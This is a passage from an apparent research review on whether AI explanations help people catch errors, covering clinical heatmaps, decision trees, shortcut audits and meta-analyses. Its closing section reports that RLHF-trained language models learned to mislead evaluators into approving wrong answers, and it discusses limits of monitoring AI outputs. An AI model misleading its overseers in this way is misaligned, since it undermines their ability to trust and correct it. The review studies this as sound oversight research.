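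A simple calculation shows how. Let p be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, A the personal cost of accepting wrong advice, and R the personal cost of rejecting right advice. A doctor who wants to minimise these costs will reject the advice when

p × A > (1 − p) × R

which is the same as

p > R / (A + R)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad for the doctor, the doctor will reject the advice when it seems more likely to be wrong than right. If rejecting right advice is twice as bad, the doctor will reject it only when the chance of an error seems to be above 67%. An explanation might then raise the doctor's estimate of that chance from 30% to 60% without changing the decision. In terms of signal detection theory, the threat of a lawsuit has moved the doctor's criterion without changing the ability to recognise errors.

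Legal protection could have the same effect. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. A law that reduced doctors' liability for accepting wrong advice, but not for rejecting right advice, would lower A and give doctors another reason to go along with the AI. A law that also protected doctors who reasonably disagreed with the AI would avoid this problem.

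### What US and EU rules require

American law gives explanations a formal role. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current interpretation of this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all four of the law's criteria is "non-device" software and is not regulated as a medical device.

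Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026).

Software that produces heatmaps over X-rays will generally not qualify for the exemption, however clear its explanations are, because software that analyses medical images is likely to count as a device under the first criterion, as CITI Program notes. A program that applies a short list of rules to a patient's record is more likely to meet the criteria. The exemption may therefore remove FDA oversight from the kind of software whose reasons are easiest to read.

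This makes sense if a professional who can review the reasons will also catch the errors, but the experiments give little support for that assumption. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, for example, people who could read a model's weights were often worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. The criterion concerns what the developer intends professionals to be able to do, not how many wrong recommendations they reject in a test.

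The 2026 guidance takes some account of time pressure. National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The agency now says it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can independently review the advice. Even a rule that a doctor is able to check may offer no protection if the patient needs treatment before the doctor can finish checking it.

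Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the system's output correctly and override it. Haas and colleagues note that the high-risk category often includes clinical systems.

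Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting outputs, but it does not require a heatmap or a decision tree, or set a minimum error-detection rate. A developer could test whether doctors reject wrong outputs, but realistic tests are difficult before approval. Haas and colleagues point out that a system generally needs certification as a medical device before doctors can use it in live practice, and that developers must demonstrate its transparency to get it certified. Their interviews about a prototype were one way to collect some evidence before certification.

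## Finding a fault in the model itself: case reports and audit experiments

Most of the reviewers described so far judged one patient at a time, often in a hurry. Explanations may be more useful to people who examine a model before a hospital starts using it. These reviewers look for faults that affect many patients, and they can spend days searching and ask colleagues for help.

### The asthma rule

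In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Cooper (1997) describes eight methods, including neural networks, a rule learner and logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

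The rule learner was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules. One of them was:

- If the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of dying from pneumonia is lower.

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the team asked doctors about this rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

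A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and knew ways to correct it. But the networks might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

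Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 patients from the project with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a graph that a person can inspect, such as risk plotted against age. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

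The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by setting the asthma score to zero or redrawing its graph. In an invented example, a patient whose other scores add up to −2.2 has a 10% risk of death. An asthma score of −0.4 lowers this to 7%. Setting the score to zero restores the 10%, and changing it to +0.4 raises the risk to 14%. An expert has to choose the repair, because the data contain too few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment to show which one is right.

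### What the reviewers had to know

As AAAS notes, nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. Explaining it was harder, because that took the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treated people with asthma, and admission to intensive care was not among the model's 46 features. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care, so the rule would have predicted their outcomes correctly.

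The reviewers also had to know what the model was for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who can use predictions of what happens under normal care, but dangerous when doctors use it to decide who gets that care.

Less surprising rules are easier to miss. The 2015 model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The original project had not recognised either problem.

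### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington rebuilt and audited hundreds of such models. The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, reports that the team was suspicious before making any heatmaps. In the training data, all the X-rays with COVID-19 could come from one source and all those without it from another, so a model could succeed by recognising the source.

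The table combines the school's account with Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

| Test | Result | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Try the models on X-rays from other hospitals | Accuracy fell by half | The models relied on something specific to the original data |
| Make saliency maps | Some highlighted the lungs, others text, arrows or image corners | Where the shortcuts might be |
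| Use a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse | The altered images usually fooled the models | The altered features affected the models' answers |
| Swap the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray | Performance depended on the markers | The text itself affected the answers |

The first test therefore showed that something was wrong, and the maps then helped the team work out what it was. The team also needed the last two tests, because a highlighted marker shows only that the model may be using it. Changing the marker and seeing the answer change is much stronger evidence.

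Reviewers might not have noticed the fault from the maps alone. Janizek warns that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many. Suppose a misleading marker appears on 2% of images. A reviewer who looks at 20 random heatmaps has a 33% chance of seeing at least one with the marker (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 100 heatmaps, the chance is 87%, but the reviewer still has to recognise the marker as a problem.

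### Faults planted on purpose

Case reports cannot show how often reviewers miss a fault, but researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of them correctly with no animal present. The heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds.

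They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With the three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

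This shortcut was easy to recognise because bamboo is not part of a dog. All the participants also saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show how people would have rated the models without heatmaps.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included a group without explanations and varied whether people knew what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to new images changed its answer to the class associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

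They tested heatmaps and two other methods. TCAV measures how strongly a concept, such as "hospital tag", affects the model's score for a class. To use it, a reviewer must name the concept and collect example images of it. The other method ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. It can expose the tag if the reviewer picks a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too.

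In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, and the researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
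| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanation methods was effective without a warning, because participants did not clearly reject the faulty model. Only TCAV with a warning brought the faulty model's rating below the middle of the scale. Even without a warning, though, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV results rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. A hospital might still buy a model rated 3.

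The researchers also tested the heatmaps without human reviewers, scoring how closely each resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. On hand X-rays, maps from the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur, so they would have been little help to a reviewer who suspected the blur.

The maps also gave false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not, so a reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell which model was faulty.

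When the images had no tag, the faulty model's maps differed from the sound model's, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods on hand X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. But comparing two models' maps helps only someone who has a sound model to compare against, and a hospital checking a new product usually doesn't have one.

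### Maps that highlight any watermark

False alarms also occurred with other models. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had none. The network trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Its AUROC was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

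Five heatmap methods gave the watermark high importance in all three networks, including the one trained without it. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether it had predicted the animal in training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, as some did in the 2018 sanity checks.

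Some of that highlighting may have been justified, because the network trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the watermarks affected its answers. Clark and colleagues also did not test Grad-CAM. Still, their results cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when researchers used a heatmap method to find that a model recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks whether or not the model had learned to rely on them. The text markers in the COVID-19 X-rays are also bright and sharp, which is another reason the swapping test was needed.

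*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than having no explanation. The experiments had 1,150 online participants, and one experiment used a biased classifier of wolves and huskies.

### Testing a suspicion

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes a heatmap as a measurement and argues that researchers rarely test the explanations they base on it. Several recent methods do include a test. *RoentMod* (2025) edits chest X-rays to see how diagnostic models respond, and finds signs that leading models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

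*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for shortcuts by looking at cases where the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose someone suspects that a model treats exclamation marks as a sign of a positive review. The relevant cases are negative reviews with exclamation marks. In an invented example, the model calls 60 of 200 such reviews positive, compared with 20 of 200 negative reviews without exclamation marks:

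z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 5

A difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But negative reviews with exclamation marks might also be more sarcastic, so the method then edits the text to test whether the exclamation marks themselves change the model's answer.

Someone still has to suspect the right cue, but software can help by pooling many explanations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a reviewer can look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, did something similar for sound. Their software cuts out the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, describes them in words and lists the concepts that recur.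 If "laughter" keeps appearing in the explanations for "applause", even a reviewer who had not suspected laughter can see that the model may be using it as a shortcut.

Pooling cannot help if people do not recognise the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use traces of a patient's age, sex or race that are not obvious to people looking at the scan. A heatmap could highlight exactly the right pixels, and the highlighted area could still look like ordinary tissue.

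### Reading a rule once

Reviewers could have seen the asthma rule even if none of the patients under review had asthma, because it was written down and applied to everyone. A reviewer using heatmaps has to come across an image with the shortcut, then guess that the model behaves the same way on other images. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people always generalize like this. For example, when they say that a model relies on a watermark, they mean that it does so in any image that has one.

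The 2015 pneumonia model had 56 graphs. A doctor who spent ten minutes on each could study them all in a little over nine hours, and the findings would apply to every future patient until someone retrained the model. Reviewing heatmaps for 10,000 patients at one minute each would take 167 hours, and the reviewer might still miss the pattern.

Part of this advantage comes from the data. "Asthma" already had a name and a medical meaning, but the pixels an X-ray model starts from have neither, so a hospital cannot get a short list of meaningful rules for X-rays just by choosing a different algorithm. The reviewers also differed. The pneumonia team had doctors, time and a reason to look for trouble, whereas many participants in the planted-fault experiments had little experience of machine learning.

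### When a readable model hides its faults

The pneumonia case may also make readable models look safer than they are, because a team that overlooks a dangerous rule doesn't know to report it. Caruana and colleagues found the lower risk for chest pain only because they examined the old data again. Their case shows that reading a model can expose a serious fault, but not how often readers find such faults. Adebayo and colleagues planted faults only in image classifiers, so their experiments don't provide that rate either.

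Related features can also disguise a bad rule. In this invented example, nearly everyone with asthma has an inhaler, and hardly anyone else does.

| Model | Score for asthma | Score for inhaler | Total for a patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | Not included | −0.4 |
| B | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The two models make almost the same predictions and are about equally accurate. A doctor would question model A. In model B, asthma raises the risk, as expected, and the doctor might suppose that inhalers protect people. Yet a hospital following either model would send the same patients home. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might move its effect to the inhaler variable. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing features can change the graphs for the other features.

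*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of disagreement in models similar to the 2015 one. Different algorithms produced readable models that were equally accurate but sometimes contradicted each other. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

Large trees are harder to audit. A tree with up to three yes-or-no questions on each path has at most 8 paths, but one with up to ten can have 1,024. The question about asthma might appear in dozens of places, lowering the predicted risk on some paths and raising it on others. No single line would then show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, so a reviewer would have to compare many paths to find out.

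Caruana and colleagues ran into the same problem of size with a second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Reading its 4,456 terms at ten minutes each would take more than 740 hours. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. They suggest sorting terms by importance when there are too many to read, but a term that affects only a small group can rank low even if it is dangerous for that group.

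## What systematic reviews can and cannot rank

The experiments with clinicians were often small and gave mixed results. A systematic review collects every study that meets stated criteria, so it can show whether a result is typical. A meta-analysis also averages the numerical results. These reviews now cover heatmaps fairly well but include hardly any studies of rules or decision trees.

### Judging the image or judging the AI

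Müller reviewed 68 studies in which people worked with saliency maps over images. Of these, 47 compared the maps with a condition without explanations. A study can appear in more than one row below because it could find different effects in different conditions.

| Effect of the maps on performance | Studies (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 (55%) |
| No effect | 33 (70%) |
| Harm | 14 (30%) |

The counts show that harm is not rare, but they do not measure the size of the effects. The studies also varied in quality. Only 36 of the 68 reported any statistical analysis, and at least 42 used lay people.

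The results depended heavily on the task. In 27 studies, participants made a decision about the image, such as which species of bird it showed. In 37, they judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer or reporting whether it relied on a shortcut. Four studies included both kinds of task. Benefits were less common in tasks about the image and appeared there mainly when the AI was right, whereas in tasks about the AI they appeared mainly when it was wrong.

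Müller's explanation is that the map serves a different purpose in each task. Someone classifying an image needs to know which features matter, and a map of a correct prediction can highlight them. A map of a wrong prediction may highlight the wrong place and give the person a reason to agree with the AI. Someone judging the AI needs to know when it will fail. People tend to assume that an AI finds the same images easy as they do. A map that highlights the background of an easy image can correct this belief, but people would expect a correct prediction on such an image even without a map.

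A clinician deciding about a patient is judging the image. If the pattern holds, heatmaps help clinicians mainly when the model has made no error.

But the evidence for the pattern is thin. For tasks about the image, Müller cites five publications. Two of them used maps to teach people new categories, and Müller's own table classifies two others as tasks about the AI. The remaining study had doctors grade diabetic eye disease. For tasks about the AI, five publications support the pattern, but four others found that maps did not help people deal with wrong predictions. Müller suggests that in some of those four, the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions.

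The benefits were most consistent when people looked for faults in a model, with eight publications reporting them. One of the eight covers the dog-breed experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, in which participants often failed to reject the faulty model outright. Two others draw on interviews with AI developers, who found maps useful for forming and testing ideas about a model's weaknesses. But some developers stopped searching once a few examples had revealed an apparent problem.

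### Favourable ratings and six safety studies

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. In 37 studies, the explanations came from attribution methods, which score the importance of features or image regions and include heatmaps. They classified only one study as rule-based. Across the studies, there were 101 uses of individual methods, including 45 of gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM and only four of methods that produce rules or trees. One of the four was AraucanaXAI, which they classified as intrinsic although it fits a surrogate tree to a black-box model.

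The table covers studies that used a dedicated measure, such as a rating scale or a test of accuracy.

| Outcome | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No effect | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review counts increased trust as favourable, but a clinician who trusts the AI more may also accept more of its errors. Ratings of understanding can mislead too. In one study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

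The figures for diagnostic decisions partly reflect the benefit of the AI's advice. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' improvement as a favourable effect, although most of it came from the prediction alone. One of the four "no effect" results comes from the Californian emergency department study, which did not measure changes in diagnosis.

The six safety studies come closest to testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, but they had fewer than 90 participants in total. Both favourable results came from designs meant to make readers think harder. One gave ten readers evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 readers similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Coloured maps made no difference to the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. In the study with mixed results, explanations made six readers more confident in both right and wrong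 predictions.

In one of the two unfavourable studies, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when the AI added maps of the tumour's location. The other, by Bergomi and colleagues in Pavia, included surrogate trees but had no comparison without explanations. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians in the Pavia study agreed with the AI on 86% of deliberately misclassified cases, but that figure covers both right and wrong predictions.

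Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk (these add up to 52, but there were 51 studies). They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, and the median number was ten. They considered the largest study, with 118 participants, the most rigorous, but its participants were not medical experts.

### What the meta-analyses found

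*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

The meta-analysis is weak evidence about whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, because it measured overall performance, which can stay the same while the error-detection rate changes. It also compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and these differed in many other ways.

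*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a more direct comparison of AI advice with and without explanations. Across 27 articles, explanations added only a small gain, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, but the types were feature attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals, with no category for decision trees. Haag grouped anchors rules with the counterfactuals.

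In a newer analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from working with AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). But they measured this gain against people working alone, so the finding does not isolate what the explanation added to the advice. They say this part of the analysis is exploratory and does not establish cause. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so the result provides little evidence about decision trees.

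Explanations may work better when people learn whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. It measured synergy in standard deviations, as the performance of people and AI together minus that of whichever did better alone.

| Studies with explanations | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
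|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Feedback might let people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors, but only ten of the 74 papers included it, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not. Alufaisan and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, and their rule explanations still made no significant difference.

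### Do maps or trees better expose false positives?

These reviews cannot show whether heatmaps or decision trees help readers catch more errors, because none reports a trial that randomly assigned readers to one or the other and counted the false positives they rejected. Müller excluded rule-based explanations. One study in Ud Din and colleagues' review used both Grad-CAM and anchors rules, but the review lists only its ratings of understanding, trust and usefulness.

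Even for heatmaps, the evidence on false positives is limited, because most of the studies Müller reviewed did not separate them from false negatives. In the study of diabetic eye disease, heatmaps improved accuracy only when the disease was present, and they led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. This is a reason for caution about heatmaps, but it does not show that decision trees would do better.

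When no trial compares two treatments directly, researchers can sometimes compare each with the same control:

advantage of maps over trees = (maps − advice alone) − (trees − advice alone)

This comparison works only if the two sets of studies are alike in everything else that could change the effect. The studies of the neurosurgeons and the clinicians in Pavia differ far too much to meet this condition.

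| | Heatmap | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Brain scans | Facts about COVID-19 patients |
| Readers | 35 neurosurgeons | 10 emergency and infectious disease doctors |
| Share of advice that was wrong | 12% | 50% |
| Own answer recorded first | Yes | No |
| Errors caught with advice alone | 47% | Not measured |
| Errors caught with the explanation | 48% | At most 28% |

The heatmap raised the share of errors surgeons caught by only one percentage point over advice alone, so the last row by itself does not show that heatmaps are much better than decision trees. The tree's effect is unknown, and the doctors in Pavia saw two other explanations beside it. They may also have caught fewer errors than the surgeons because they had not committed to an answer first, or because borderline admissions are harder to judge than tumours.

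Researchers usually test heatmaps on images and trees on measurements, so a difference in results could come from the data rather than the explanations, and more studies of the same kind would not separate the two. The task matters too. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the effects of different forms of AI support depended strongly on the task. In visual reasoning, most of the gain came from the AI's prediction, and the formats added to it did not differ significantly.

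Even studies of the same specialty and organ can be hard to compare when their designs differ. Ud Din and colleagues describe one prostate imaging study in which ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, and another, designed differently, in which seven radiologists responded well to explanations based on clinical concepts.

There may also be no single ranking, because saliency maps and decision trees can expose different mistakes. In an invented example, a saliency map exposes 40% of the false positives caused by the model relying on the wrong part of the image, but only 10% of those caused by a wrong measurement. A decision tree exposes 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second.

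| Causes of 100 false positives | Caught with heatmap | Caught with tree |
|---|---|---|
| 80 wrong place, 20 wrong measurement | 34 | 18 |
| 20 wrong place, 80 wrong measurement | 16 | 42 |

A hospital would need to know which mistakes its own model makes before choosing between them.

### The missing trial

A fair trial would explain the same outputs with both saliency maps and decision trees. Researchers could use a concept bottleneck model, in which a network first estimates features that people can name and then classifies the image from those features. On chest X-rays, the network might estimate the size of a shadow and the sharpness of its edge, and a small decision tree could use these to label the image "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Researchers could also make a saliency map for the same output.

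Researchers comparing the two explanations would randomly assign readers to see the model's verdict alone, with a heatmap, or with the path through the decision tree. All three groups should see the estimated features. Otherwise, an advantage for the tree might come from the extra measurements.

The main result would be the share of false positives that readers reject. The trial should also include enough true positives to show whether readers reject more of those too, since an explanation that only makes readers more suspicious would raise both rejection rates.

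Suppose readers catch 30% of false positives with one display and 40% with another. The number of judgements of wrong outputs needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error-detection rates. The usual 5% significance level gives z₁ = 1.960, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) gives z₂ = 0.842:

n = 2.802² × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 354

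This formula treats every judgement as independent, but sceptical readers tend to reject more outputs than trusting ones. If each reader judges m wrong outputs and the correlation between one reader's judgements is r, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten wrong outputs per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 673 judgements, or 68 readers, for a total of 204 readers across the three groups.

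| Difference to detect | Wrong outputs per reader | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% against 40% | 10 | 68 |
| 30% against 40% | 20 | 52 |
| 30% against 40%, corrected for three comparisons | 10 | 90 |
| 35% against 40% | 10 | About 280 |

Studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review had a median of ten readers in total. Even a trial with ten readers per group could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if the rate reached about 56%. Doubling the number of wrong outputs each reader sees reduces the number of readers needed per group by only 16, because extra judgements from the same person add less information than judgements from new readers.

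The calculation allows for differences between readers but not between cases. If everyone judged the same ten false positives, the result might depend on a few unusual X-rays, however many readers took part. Researchers could instead draw each reader's ten cases at random from a pool of 200 false positives. The 680 judgements in each group would then cover each one three or four times.

The researchers would also have to choose how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong 20% of the time, each reader would need to judge 50 cases to see ten errors, but such frequent mistakes might make readers unusually suspicious. At a more realistic 5%, each reader would need to judge 200 cases. Testing whether feedback changes the comparison between maps and trees would double the number of readers to 408, if half of them got feedback and every group still had 68.

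## People checking the answers and stated reasoning of language models

The clinical results apply only partly to frontier language models. Clinicians usually check a model that answers one narrow question about a patient they can examine, while an overseer of a language model might have to check a legal memo, an answer about chemistry or a program that the model spent hours writing. The overseer may know less about the subject than a doctor knows about medicine, and there may be far too many answers to read. The language model also writes its own explanation, and its training may favour answers that look right.

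### How the overseer's job differs

The neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours could usually do the task unaided, but someone checking ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code can't produce their own answer to compare. Results from novices may therefore be a better guide to how well people check language models than results from specialists. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the worst at correcting wrong suggestions. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's answer is one of the more successful remedies, but it is little use to people who can't do the task.

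People's own ability to do a task may decline as they use AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, who look inside the bowel for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

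Some language model outputs are easier to verify than a diagnosis from an X-ray. A programmer can run tests on code, and proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof without anyone following the argument. Fok and Weld theorize that explanations help when they let the reader verify the answer. If they are right, people should oversee these tasks much better than they oversee diagnoses.

The explanations also differ in that Grad-CAM applies the same formula to every image, whereas a language model writes a new text for each answer. Research on whether heatmaps highlight the diseased area therefore provides little evidence about language models. The more relevant clinical result is that participants in Kayser and colleagues' study caught fewer errors with text explanations than with heatmaps.

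Developers typically train X-ray classifiers to match recorded diagnoses, but they train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, and a rater who misses an error rewards it. This training can remove the visible flaws that would have warned a reader while leaving the errors in place. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of these models' errors than the detection rates from clinical studies suggest.

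The volume of output also makes errors harder to catch. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, says people are unlikely to be able to keep monitoring AI agents by hand as the agents become more widely used and their actions more complex. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day, 1% of them wrong, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 333 hours. Checking a sample of 500 would take about 17 hours, and the sample would contain about five errors. A reviewer who caught half of those would stop two or three of the day's 100 errors.

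This makes the clinical findings on time pressure more relevant. But an overseer who samples outputs from many users can also notice a recurring fault, unlike the doctors who dismissed the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts one patient at a time.

### Early experiments with convincing wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict and explanation, and others read passages from a search engine. People with explanations worked faster than people with passages and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. Showing people arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they were not significantly more accurate than people with search passages. With only 16 people per group, the study could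 have missed moderate differences.

Because an explanation contains only what the model put there, a model that has reached the wrong verdict on a claim will tend to leave out the facts that contradict its verdict. A passage from a search engine may include evidence against the claim.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. The models answered questions about a long text and completed programming tasks. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

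After the model was trained on evaluators' approval, they approved more of its answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming tasks. None of the heatmap experiments tested this effect, because none used a model trained on readers' approval.

In a further test, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. The answers became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This training therefore avoided most of the misleading persuasion, but left people hesitant to accept correct answers. Developers can use such a reward only where they know the right answer, and they need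 human oversight least in those cases.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta got half of them wrong. Participants saw its answers alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The researchers obtained the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

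When there are only two possible answers, the error-detection rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers rejected. The last column shows how well reviewers could tell right answers from wrong ones, and is calculated from the two rejection rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 21.8% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 17.2% | −0.17 |
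| Sources | 26.6% | 31.8% | 0.15 |
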